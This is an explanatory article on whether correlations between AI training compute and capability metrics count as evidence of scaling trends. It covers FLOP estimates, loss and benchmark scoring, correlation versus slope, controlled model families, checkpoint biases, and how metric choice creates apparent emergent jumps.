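# Correlations between training compute and capability as evidence of scaling trends

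## What is correlated with what

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train an AI model. A capability metric is any number researchers use to measure what the model can do, such as the percentage of exam questions it answers correctly. Over time, developers have used more compute to train models, and models have become better at such tests. Many studies of AI progress plot compute against capability and report how closely the points follow a line. Analysts often treat a close fit as evidence of a scaling trend, a regular relation in which more compute brings more capability. Whether it is such evidence depends on where the points come from, how the analyst measured each axis, and what the analyst wants to conclude from the line.

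### Training compute

The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation: a single addition or multiplication. A language model is a large array of adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights. It takes in text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for every possible next token. In that forward pass each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, hence 2 FLOP. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and costs about twice as much again. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, arrived in this way at about 6 FLOP per parameter per training token, which gives the usual estimate:

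C ≈ 6ND

Training compute C, measured in FLOP, is approximately 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The approximation gives C ≈ 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, about 2% above their budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, which was the same as that of an earlier model called Gopher. More detailed counts, such as the one in *ScAn-Bench* (2026), add terms for the length of the text passages and the size of the vocabulary.

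Some models, known as mixtures of experts, send each token through only part of the network, so N counts only their active parameters. In the list of open models in *ÜberWeb* (2026), Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters but only 13 billion active ones, and its training compute works out to 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Qwen3-8B has a fiftieth of the total parameters but used more compute, 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

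The result is "an estimate, not a measured total", as *Limite 1B* (2026) puts it beside a chart that counts different training stages for different models. Most estimates cover pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training, which is everything after that, has to be calculated separately. For reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and training rewards the good attempts, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts up to 10 FLOP per parameter for each token the model writes: 2 to write it, 2 to run a reference model over it and 6 to learn from it. Distilled models learn from another model's output, so some of the compute behind them went into that other model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) therefore leaves them out of its compute fits.

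Many developers publish neither N nor D. For their models, the research group Epoch AI, which keeps a large public database of models, estimates training compute by multiplying chip time by the chip's peak speed and by the share of that peak that training runs typically reach, around 30–50%. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to these methods, gives 90% intervals of a factor of 3 either way for estimates labelled confident, 10 for likely ones and about 31 for speculative ones, which include GPT-4's. Sometimes the group has to infer compute from a model's benchmark scores. It rightly tells users to drop those entries from any analysis of compute against benchmarks, since such points sit near the trend by construction.

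### Loss, benchmark scores and the logarithmic axis

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). If a model gave probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 to three successive tokens, the three terms are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, and the loss is 1.03. Pretraining loss is also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity.

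Loss has the attraction of being smooth and general, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed it as a yardstick for comparing developers' models. It is still a measure of prediction and not of success at tasks. It also takes no account of reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. (This is the first author of the 2020 paper, now chief science officer at Anthropic.)

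A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the most common score is accuracy, the percentage of right answers. Accuracy has a ceiling at 100% and, on multiple-choice tests, a floor at the level of guessing. Small models can stay at that floor even when trained with much more compute. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) screened eleven benchmarks on models trained with up to 10²⁰ FLOP. Scores on eight of them rose clearly with compute. Accuracy on WinoGrande, a two-choice test, was 50.8% at the largest budget, about the level of guessing, and accuracy on BoolQ fell. Some analysts therefore combine many benchmarks into one index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, whose units have no meaning outside the index. Epoch AI puts GPT-5 at 150.0 on this index and GPT-5.4 Pro, released seven months later, at 158.6.

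Researchers almost always plot training compute on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step is a tenfold increase. One reason is that compute spans a billionfold range, which would press nearly every model against the left edge of an ordinary axis. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models with less than 10¹⁷ FLOP to find the level of guessing on their benchmarks, while the first model that Epoch AI estimated at over 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. The other reason is that gains tend to depend on the ratio by which compute increases rather than the amount added. In the 2020 fits of Kaplan and colleagues, loss is proportional to C⁻⁰·⁰⁵ when compute, C, is well allocated, so every tenfold increase in compute cuts loss by about 11%.

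### Correlation and slope

Write x for the logarithm (base 10) of each model's compute, y for its score, and x̄ and ȳ for the averages. The Pearson correlation coefficient is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

The Pearson coefficient, r, runs from −1 to 1 and reaches either end only when the points lie exactly on a straight line. When the metric is loss, a strong relation gives a value near −1, because loss falls as compute rises. Many papers instead report R², which for a straight-line fit is r squared. The Spearman coefficient applies the same calculation to the ranks of the values, so only their order counts.

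Using log compute instead of raw compute can change the Pearson correlation with capability, but not the Spearman correlation. Suppose five models, trained with 10²¹, 10²², 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, score 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80. The Pearson correlation is 1 against log compute and 0.76 against raw compute. The Spearman correlation is 1 in both cases.

The slope answers a different question, namely how much the metric changes for each tenfold increase in compute:

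b = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)²

Here are two invented sets of scores for models at the same five budgets.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Score, set A (%) | Score, set B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 15 | 48.6 |
| 10²² | 45 | 49.8 |
| 10²³ | 50 | 50.0 |
| 10²⁴ | 55 | 50.2 |
| 10²⁵ | 85 | 51.4 |
| Pearson r | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Slope, points per tenfold | 15 | 0.6 |

Set B is set A with each score's distance from 50 divided by 25. This shrinks the trend and the scatter around it by the same factor, and r depends only on the ratio between them, so r is the same in both sets. On the fitted lines, gaining ten points takes about 4.6 times the compute in set A and about 46 quadrillion times in set B. Readers therefore need the slope as well as r to tell how much scores rise with compute.

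### History

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's loss falls as a power law in model size, data and compute, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. This was the first widely used scaling law for language models. A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives loss or score as a function of such inputs. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and revised the advice on how to split a compute budget between model size and data. For ten times the compute, the 2020 work had recommended a model 5.5 times larger, trained on 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. Researchers then turned from loss to benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) covered 36 model sizes over five orders of magnitude of compute and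 found that overall scores followed an S-curve fairly smoothly, while scores on single tasks were much more erratic. By 2025, Krajewski and colleagues were fitting accuracy directly to compute, without using loss as an intermediate step.

### Three kinds of data

A chart of score against compute may draw its points from a single training run. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training, and the release of *OLMo* (2024), an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, included more than 500 of them at intervals of 1,000 steps. N is constant within a run, so compute rises only because the model has seen more tokens. However, developers usually lower the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights, on a schedule, and many also change the data. *Olmo 3* (2025) defines its training stages by these two changes. Hoffmann and colleagues found that an early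 checkpoint from a long run has a higher loss than a model of the same size whose schedule ended at that point, so a checkpoint is a poor substitute for a finished run of equal compute. Scores also fluctuate between neighbouring checkpoints, so *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (2025), which calculates the compute behind every checkpoint, smooths its curves over windows of 20.

In a controlled family, one team trains many separate models with different amounts of compute and keeps the recipe fixed. Most fitted scaling laws are based on data from such families. Krajewski and colleagues ran 130 such experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and their main runs all used one architecture, one tokenizer and one mixture of web text, code and mathematics. To increase compute, a team has to use more parameters, more tokens or both, and the choice affects capability. Chinchilla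 used the same amount of compute as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the tokens, and scored over 7 points higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. To control for this, Krajewski and colleagues first fixed the ratio at 20 tokens per parameter, so that a hundredfold increase in compute always meant a model ten times larger trained on ten times the text. They also increased batch size, the amount of text per training step, by a set rule.

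The remaining kind is the observational sample, which compares models that different developers built for their own purposes. Such samples are cheap, and they reach scales at which no academic team could afford to train. They can also be large. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used about 7,000 models and model versions from 2022 to 2026. But almost everything besides compute also varies: architecture, data, post-training, release date, test set-up and the quality of the compute estimate. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024), a general capability score drawn from several benchmarks followed log compute closely within a single model family, with R² above 0.9. The lines differed across families because some developers got more capability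 out of each FLOP than others.

### What a correlation may have to support

The weakest claim is that scores rose with compute among the models on the chart. All three kinds of data can support it. A high correlation coefficient is nearly equivalent to this claim, provided that nobody inferred the compute from the scores.

The claim that more compute would raise scores goes further than a correlation because it is causal. It means that if the developer had spent more compute and changed nothing else, the model would have scored higher. A team that trains a controlled family runs roughly that experiment, so the correlation supports the claim for that recipe and that way of dividing the budget. A single run supports only the narrower claim that training this model for longer, on this schedule and this data, went along with better scores. In an observational sample, later models tend to have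 both more compute and better recipes, so one would expect a high r whether the gains came mainly from compute or mainly from recipes.

The strongest claim is that the trend will continue at larger scale. Even a controlled family supports this only indirectly, because the claim concerns models outside the range of the data, where the relation may have a different shape. The line through set A above passes 100% before it reaches 10²⁷ FLOP, so it must bend, and its r of 0.95 doesn't show where. Kaplan and colleagues saw no departure from their power laws for loss at the upper end of their range, but noted that the curves must flatten before loss reaches zero. A forecast can also come true for reasons that have little to do with compute. If training recipes keep improving as fast as budgets grow, a line through public models may hold for years and still mislead a developer who multiplies the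 budget by ten but keeps last year's recipe.

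## Families of models trained to vary compute

A controlled family of models is the strongest design for showing that compute itself raises capability. The experimenter sets the compute and trains every model with the same recipe, so improvements in recipes over time cannot produce the trend.

A recent example is Delphi, an open suite of models from the Marin team, trained with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. According to *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, Marin's card for one of these models, a single recipe turns each compute budget into a model configuration. Models that share only a brand name may be much less alike. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) compares Delphi with four series of released models, including Qwen3 and Gemma-3, and counts only Delphi as a series explicitly trained on one data recipe.

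### Fitting a power law

Hoffmann and colleagues chose nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and trained models of several sizes at each. For a given budget and model size, C ≈ 6ND gives the number of training tokens. Some of the resulting models have unbalanced ratios of tokens to parameters. The Delphi model on Marin's card has 6.7 billion parameters and was trained on only 7 billion tokens, about one per parameter, while the largest Delphi model was trained on about 24 per parameter.

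At a fixed compute budget, a model that is too large is trained on too little text, and one that is too small cannot make full use of its training text. Loss therefore follows a U-shaped curve as model size increases. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a parabola to the curve for each budget and took its lowest point as the best size. As compute C increased, the best model size N grew as C⁰·⁴⁹ and the best number of training tokens D grew as C⁰·⁵¹.

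They also fitted a single formula to the final losses of their runs:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data, because text can't be predicted perfectly. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text. Hoffmann and colleagues searched for the values of the five constants that bring the logarithm of the predicted loss closest to the logarithm of the measured loss. They measured the error with the Huber loss, which limits the influence of outlying runs, and started from many different points because a search can get stuck on a poor solution.

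*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the original paper's result, recovered the precise values E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, α = 0.3392, B = 410.7 and β = 0.2849 from that paper's source files. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the second and third terms are 0.085 and 0.142, giving a loss of 1.92. For Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, they are 0.053 and 0.221, giving 1.97. Compared with Chinchilla, Gopher's extra parameters lower the loss by 0.032, but its smaller amount of training text raises it by 0.078.

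To express loss in terms of compute alone, one substitutes the best N and D for each budget. Both terms then shrink at the same rate, and the formula becomes

L = E + K/Cᵞ, where γ = αβ/(α + β)

With the constants above, γ is about 0.155, so each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the loss in excess of E. On logarithmic axes, L − E is a straight line with slope −γ, while L is a curve that flattens towards E. How straight the points look, and hence how high the correlation is, depends partly on which part of the curve the budgets cover.

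Researchers can then extrapolate by putting a larger C into the formula. Marin did this when it registered a forecast for the largest Delphi run, and the run's final loss came within 0.2% of the forecast.

The constants can be much less certain than such a forecast. *Chinchilla Scaling* refitted the formula to 240 data points, and estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing 240 points at random, with replacement, and fitting again. It estimated B at 2,085 with a standard error of 1,293, compared with the original 411, and E at 1.82 with a standard error of 0.03, compared with 1.69. But a change in one constant can largely offset a change in another. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2025) fitted the same formula to losses for 485 published models in more than 40 families. A tended to move with α, and B with β, so three combinations accounted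 for over 99% of the variation in the five constants. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) calls this problem the Rashomon effect, in which quite different models describe the same data about equally well. Such fits can agree closely within the range of the data and still diverge far beyond it.

### Two routes to a benchmark score

Loss is the easy case. To forecast a benchmark score, a team can go through loss or straight from compute.

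The two-step route fits one curve from compute to loss and another from loss to accuracy, Q:

L = E + A/Cᵅ

Q = b + a/(1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

The second curve is S-shaped, where b is the floor, a is the height of the rise, L₀ is the loss at the midpoint and k is the steepness. The loss is often measured on the benchmark's correct answers rather than on general text. This loss is useful because it starts to improve at lower compute than benchmark scores do. Marin reports that below about 10²¹ FLOP the Delphi models' scores stay near chance, even where the probabilities they give to correct answers improve smoothly.

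The direct route has only two constants for each benchmark. Krajewski and colleagues proposed

−ln Q = A/Cᵅ

Suppose models score 30% at 10²⁰ FLOP and 45% at 10²¹. Then −ln Q, where Q is the score as a fraction, falls from 1.20 to 0.80, or about a third. If it falls by the same proportion with every further tenfold increase in compute, the next scores are 59%, 70% and 79%. Unlike a straight line, this curve can never pass 100%. For multiple-choice tests, Krajewski and colleagues first rescale accuracy so that guessing counts as 0. On a test where guessing gives 25%, a score of 55% becomes (55 − 25)/(100 − 25), or 40%.

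They compared the two routes on models of up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion tokens. They fitted each method to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and then predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute. The table gives averages over their benchmarks. The "bend" is an extra term that lets the curve change slope once.

| Method | R² on the fitted models | Mean error on larger models (percentage points) |
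|---|---|---|
| Direct, two constants | 0.986 | 1.5 |
| Direct, with a bend | 0.993 | 2.0 |
| Two-step, straight line from loss to accuracy | 0.943 | 4.4 |
| Two-step, S-curve from loss to accuracy | 0.974 | 4.7 |

The method with the highest R² did not give the best forecasts. The two-step S-curve's forecast error is three times that of the two-constant law, although their R² values differ by only 0.012.

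Krajewski and colleagues attribute the difference to compounding errors. The first curve gives a slightly wrong loss, and the second carries that error into the accuracy forecast and adds its own. Suppose accuracy rises by 25 points when loss falls by 0.1. Forecasting a loss of 2.02 when the actual loss is 2.00, a 1% error, would then make the accuracy forecast 5 points too low. They also write that the two-step fits often match the training data better than the direct ones. That may be true on particular benchmarks, but in the averages above, the simple direct law has a higher R² than either two-step method.

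Their result applies to tests on which the small models already do better than chance. When fitting the direct law, they left out every run that scored less than 5 points above guessing, and their largest extrapolation was less than a factor of ten. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried to predict a harder case, the largest Delphi model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model scored 25.9%. A direct S-curve fitted to models of up to 10²² FLOP gave a prediction 12 points too low, because nearly all of those models scored close to zero. The two-step method did worse when fitted to the smaller Delphi models alone, predicting almost no rise and missing by 16 to 24 points. The loss was informative, but the second curve still had to be fitted to scores near zero.

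One remedy is to fit the second curve to outside models that already do well on the test, as Marin does. Van Adrichem and colleagues object that a developer training beyond the scale of any public model has no suitable outside models to use. When they tried this remedy, the second curve fitted well, but small errors in the forecast loss still produced large errors in predicted accuracy. The remedy also assumes that a given loss corresponds to the same task performance in different families. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites earlier work in which models with identical pretraining loss differed substantially on tasks. In *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case among models that refine a whole passage at once instead of writing it word by word. One such model, with 1.7 billion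 parameters, had a worse loss than a conventional model but beat it on GSM8K after fine-tuning. Researchers can compute only a bound on the loss for these models, so ordinary families probably differ less.

Van Adrichem and colleagues' own remedy is to make the test easier by degrees. They show a model part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model influence its choice of words, so that even small models score above zero. They then fit accuracy to both compute and the amount of help, and use the fit to forecast accuracy with no help. With the stronger-model version, they forecast the GSM8K score of the 10²³ FLOP model to within 3 points using only models of at most 10²⁰ FLOP.

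### Three laws for generative tests

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, compared three scaling laws for generative tests, where a model has to write out an answer instead of choosing one from a list. They tested Pythia, a family of models in eight sizes from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, a set of competition problems. They measured the pass rate at k attempts, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds.

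All three laws describe F, the negative logarithm of the pass rate. In the third law, G is the negative logarithm of the average probability that a model assigns to a reference solution. The constants differ by law and by k.

| What the law uses | Formula | How far below the target the constants stay stable |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | F = E + A/Cᵅ | about 1.5–2.5 orders of magnitude |
| Parameters and tokens | F = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ | about 1.5–2.5 orders of magnitude |
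| Likelihood of reference solutions | F = E + K·Gᵖ | about 5 orders of magnitude |

To get the last column, Schaeffer and colleagues took the most expensive Pythia model, at 2.16 × 10²² FLOP, as the target. They fitted each law only to models below some compute limit, then raised the limit step by step and noted when the fitted constants stopped changing. For the first two laws, this required including models with roughly 1/300 to 1/30 of the target's compute. For the third, models with 1/100,000 of the target's compute were enough.

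Stable constants did not clearly improve forecasts. All three laws predicted the target about equally well, though the compute law was slightly worse when k was small and the likelihood law was slightly worse when k was large. The third law takes a measurement of the model as its input, so to use it before the large model exists, a team has to first forecast that measurement from compute and then predict the target from it.

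The fitted floors deserve little trust. For a single attempt, the floor E is about 2 in the compute law and 3.87 in the law for parameters and tokens. Taken literally, these values would cap the pass rate on GSM8K at about 14% and 2% respectively, although both laws were fitted to the same models. With a few hundred attempts per problem, both floors fall to about zero, and the compute law becomes a pure power law.

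### Checkpoints from unfinished runs

Schaeffer and colleagues used eight existing checkpoints of each Pythia size in place of finished models, and trained no models themselves. This approach is common and takes little compute, but a checkpoint is a poor substitute for a finished run of equal compute because its learning rate has not yet decayed.

Many runs follow a cosine schedule, in which the learning rate η at step t depends on the planned length T:

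η(t) = η_min + ½(η_max − η_min)(1 + cos(πt/T))

If the learning rate is due to end at a tenth of its peak, it is still at 55% of the peak halfway through, whereas the rate in a run planned to stop there would already be at 10%. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) explains why this matters by analogy with a river valley. A high rate moves the weights quickly along the valley but also makes them bounce between its steep walls. Lowering the rate damps the bouncing, and the loss drops. A mid-run checkpoint has moved along the valley but has not yet had that final drop in loss.

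The training curves of Hoffmann and colleagues show the effect. They trained each model size on four schedules of different lengths and found, for 1,500 levels of compute, which run had the lowest loss at that point. In every case, that run was in its last 15%. They argue that the same effect misled Kaplan and colleagues, who had trained all their models on one schedule length. Losses measured partway through a run made short training look worse than it is, which contributed to the advice to use most additional compute for larger models instead of more text.

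The bias may also change the slope. In *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025), lowering the learning rate appeared to reduce final loss more in larger models. If that holds generally, a line fitted to unfinished checkpoints will understate how much loss falls as models get larger.

Choshen and colleagues nevertheless found that scaling laws fitted to whole training curves, including intermediate checkpoints, predicted loss substantially better than laws fitted only to the ends of runs. They fitted more than 1,000 laws, each time predicting the loss of the largest models in a family from the smaller ones. The exception was data from the very beginning of training, when loss is erratic. For some families, including Pythia, dropping the first 10 billion tokens cut the error from over 15% to between 4% and 10%.

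Both findings can be right because the tests were different. Most families in their collection have few models, so the extra points reduce the influence of any one odd run. They also accepted an error of about 4%, roughly the variation in loss between runs that differ only in their random starting weights, and a modest bias from the schedule could fall within that margin. Their targets were also checkpoints, taken from the last 70% of the largest models' runs. Many of these still had a fairly high learning rate, so part of the bias affected both the predictions and the targets and cancelled out.

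Intermediate checkpoints therefore help when a team has only a few runs, wants the approximate loss of a larger model on a similar schedule, and leaves out the start of training. They are poorly suited to comparing short runs with long ones, dividing a budget between size and data, or estimating a slope precisely. They are more useful when a family's settings suit each model size. *Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma et al., 2026) found that the loss curves of such a family collapse onto one shared shape, so a partly finished run can be used to estimate its own final loss.

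The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a schedule that avoids most of the problem. It holds the learning rate constant after a short warm-up. Whenever the developers needed a finished model, they copied the run and lowered the rate to zero on the copy while the original continued. In a trial of 500,000 steps, or about 2 trillion tokens, long decays of this kind beat a cosine schedule on both loss and benchmark scores.

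The branches still share one peak learning rate, though, and the best peak may depend on the length of the run. Delphi's recipe halves the rate for every tenfold increase in tokens. Evidence is mixed on whether skipping the decay altogether does harm. In *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026), a constant rate gave significantly worse scaling on a particle-physics task, whereas earlier work on language models had found that the best use of compute was the same with or without decay.

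### What a controlled family leaves open

Even with finished models, if the ratio of training tokens to parameters is fixed, model size and the amount of text grow together as compute increases, so their effects can't be separated using those runs alone. Krajewski and colleagues therefore also trained models at four ratios besides their usual 20 tokens per parameter and fitted −ln Q = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ. The average error was 1.8 points on runs they had kept out of the fit, which had the largest compute budgets or the highest ratio, 160 tokens per parameter.

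Training settings that stay the same across a family may suit one scale better than another. *Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) found that the best combination of batch size and weight decay (which pulls the weights towards zero) changed systematically with the number of tokens per parameter. If a team tunes its settings on small models and keeps them, the large models underperform and the slope comes out too shallow. Tuning on large models makes it too steep. Most teams now adjust settings by a rule, as Krajewski and colleagues did when they tuned the learning rate on a small model and transferred it to larger ones. Any error in the rule that grows with scale will then look like an effect of compute. Because most families are trained with a narrow range of fixed settings, *Gemstones* (McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2025) released over 4,000 checkpoints of models with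 different shapes, learning rates and cooldowns to study such choices.

The slope also depends on the training data. When Krajewski and colleagues switched from their mixture of web text, code and mathematics to web text alone, scores on general questions still rose with compute, but scores on code and mathematics stayed near chance. Comparing their family with Delphi suggests how much the training recipe can matter. Their absolute and relative errors on GSM8K imply that their largest models, with at most 4 × 10²² FLOP, scored near 60%, while the Delphi model scored 25.9% with more than twice the compute. Differences in prompting and grading may explain some of the gap, but a tenth of Krajewski and colleagues' training text came from a collection of mathematical reasoning.

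Finally, most families have one model per budget, so chance differences between runs affect the fit. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained additional Delphi models from different random starting points and averaged the scores at each budget below the largest. Using the stronger-model version of their method, they got a mean forecast error of 3.3 points with the averages and 10.2 points with the original single runs.

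## How the choice of metric changes the correlation

The same models can show a high or low correlation between training compute and capability depending on how researchers score their answers. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced this effect question by question on multiple-choice tests. The study is dated, since its largest models have 13 billion parameters, but the scoring rule it examines is still common.

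### From log-probability to accuracy

The models came from five families. Some were finished models of different sizes, others were checkpoints from a single training run, and the Pythia family included both. For each family, Schaeffer and colleagues correlated training compute with the score on each question, so a benchmark of 1,000 questions gives 1,000 correlations per family. They then counted how many of these correlations were high.

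They did this for several scores, each calculated from the one before. In the table, p is the probability that a model gives to the text of an answer, out of everything it could have written. The last column gives their Spearman correlations for ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

| Score on one question | Formula | Questions with a correlation above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the right answer | log p(right) | about 90% |
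| Probability of the right answer | p(right) | about 90% |
| Share among the listed choices | p(right) / sum of p over all choices | about 40% |
| Accuracy | 1 if the right answer has the largest share, otherwise 0 | lower still |

Changing the metric from log-probability to probability keeps the models in the same order, so the Spearman correlations stay the same, but the Pearson correlations can change. The correlations drop sharply when the formula includes the wrong choices. Schaeffer and colleagues also tried the Brier score, which varies smoothly because it adds up the squared errors in the shares, and got much the same result as for the share. A smooth metric therefore does not restore the correlation if it still depends on the wrong choices. For most other benchmarks and model families, ranking the metrics by correlation gave the same order.

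If a model gives the right answer on a four-choice question a probability of 0.4, its score depends on how the remaining 0.6 is divided. The model scores 1 if the 0.6 is spread evenly over the wrong choices and 0 if it all falls on one of them. More compute can even lower the score while raising the probability of the right answer. For example, a small model might give the right answer 0.02 and the wrong ones 0.01, 0.005 and 0.005. The right answer then has 50% of the total for the four choices, and the model gets the question right. A larger model might give the right answer 0.10 and the wrong ones 0.15, 0.03 and 0.02. The probability of the right answer is five times higher, but its share has fallen to 33%, and the larger model gets the question wrong because one wrong choice has a higher probability.

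Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities a model assigns to the right and wrong choices both tend to rise with compute, plausibly because a better model learns what sort of text could fill the gap. But for any given probability of the right choice, the probability of the wrong ones varied by many orders of magnitude. Predicting accuracy on a question therefore requires predicting the probability of the most likely wrong choice as well as that of the right one.

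Part of the final drop in correlation, from share to accuracy, occurs because accuracy on a single question is either 0 or 1, so many models tie. If the smallest of eight models in a family gets a question wrong and the other seven get it right, accuracy never falls as compute rises, yet the Spearman correlation is only 0.58. If the four smallest get it wrong and the four largest get it right, the correlation is 0.87. Benchmark averages can therefore rise smoothly even when correlations on single questions are low, as with the averages that the direct laws of Krajewski and colleagues fit closely. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that shifts among the wrong choices do not average out. They are right that average accuracy need not follow the average probability of the right answer, but the effect of chance variation in which questions change from wrong to right does shrink as the number of questions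 grows.

Later work has kept the probabilities and modelled the questions explicitly. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, used 6,612 checkpoints and 37,682 questions from ten benchmarks. Their method comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty z and a sharpness d:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d(θ − z)))

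Truong and colleagues estimated each model's ability from the probability it assigned to the correct choice, instead of from whether its answer was right or wrong. On their scale, a model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance of answering it correctly. They found that estimated ability rises roughly linearly with log compute. Once they had calibrated the questions on existing models, 50 questions per benchmark were enough to estimate a new model's trend. In their simulations, calibration from probabilities worked with as few as two models, while calibration from right and wrong answers needed 30 to 60 times as many.

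### Exact match and sudden jumps

Tests where the model writes out its answer have a similar problem. Many use exact match, which counts an answer as right only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability q, independently of the others, it gets a five-token answer right with probability q⁵. The table shows this for three invented models.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Chance of each token being right | Exact match, 5 tokens | Exact match, 20 tokens |
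|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.000001 |
| 10²² | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.0008 |
| 10²³ | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| Pearson r with log compute | 1 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Spearman correlation | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The ranks agree perfectly in every column, but the scores rise in different ways. The chance of getting each token right rises in a straight line. On 20-token answers, the first two models look incapable and the third seems to have acquired a new skill.

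Researchers call a skill emergent when it is absent in smaller models and appears abruptly in larger ones. Wei and colleagues reported many such cases in 2022, and a year later Schaeffer and others argued that the choice of metric had produced them. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, the choice of metric explains some of the reported cases but not all. Researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous metrics, the loss on individual examples, and internal representations during single training runs. If a jump remains when researchers score the same outputs with a continuous metric, then an all-or-nothing metric such as exact match did not cause it.

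A jump that vanishes under this check may still matter to users. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that the dispute is also about what counts as mastering a task. Someone who needs a whole line of code to be correct gets little from a model that is right 17% of the time and much more from one that is right 59% of the time, even if the chance of getting each token right rose smoothly.

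### Floors, ceilings and noise

A test gives little information about models near its floor or ceiling. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that the ceiling can be below 100% because some benchmarks contain errors. Suppose six models, each trained with ten times the compute of the previous one, score 25, 25, 25, 45, 65 and 85% on a test where guessing gives 25%. The Pearson correlation is 0.93, and the fitted slope is 12.6 points per tenfold increase in compute. But the actual slope is zero over the first three models and 20 from the third onwards, so the fitted slope is wrong for both ranges. With real data, chance would also shuffle the order of the three models at the floor, which would lower the Spearman correlation.

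Chance also affects scores through the choice of test questions. On a test of 1,000 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 50% has a standard error of 1.6 points from this source alone. Scores also vary because the model itself changes from one checkpoint to the next. Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, followed seven models of 150 million to 13 billion parameters through pretraining. Scores rose over the long run, but in eight of nine task categories they kept fluctuating between neighbouring checkpoints. Over the last fifth of the largest model's run, its multiple-choice score averaged 50.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points. Answers to many individual questions kept switching between right and wrong well beyond early training, and larger models were no steadier than small ones.

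The average over all categories had a standard deviation of only 0.6 points, because swings in individual categories partly cancel. Nishida and colleagues reduced the standard deviation to 0.4 by averaging the weights of neighbouring checkpoints, which also raised the score slightly.

Random error of this kind pulls a correlation towards zero. The reliability of a measurement is the share of its variance across models that reflects real differences and not error. If the errors in compute and score are unrelated to each other and to the true values, then

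observed r = true r × √(reliability of compute × reliability of score)

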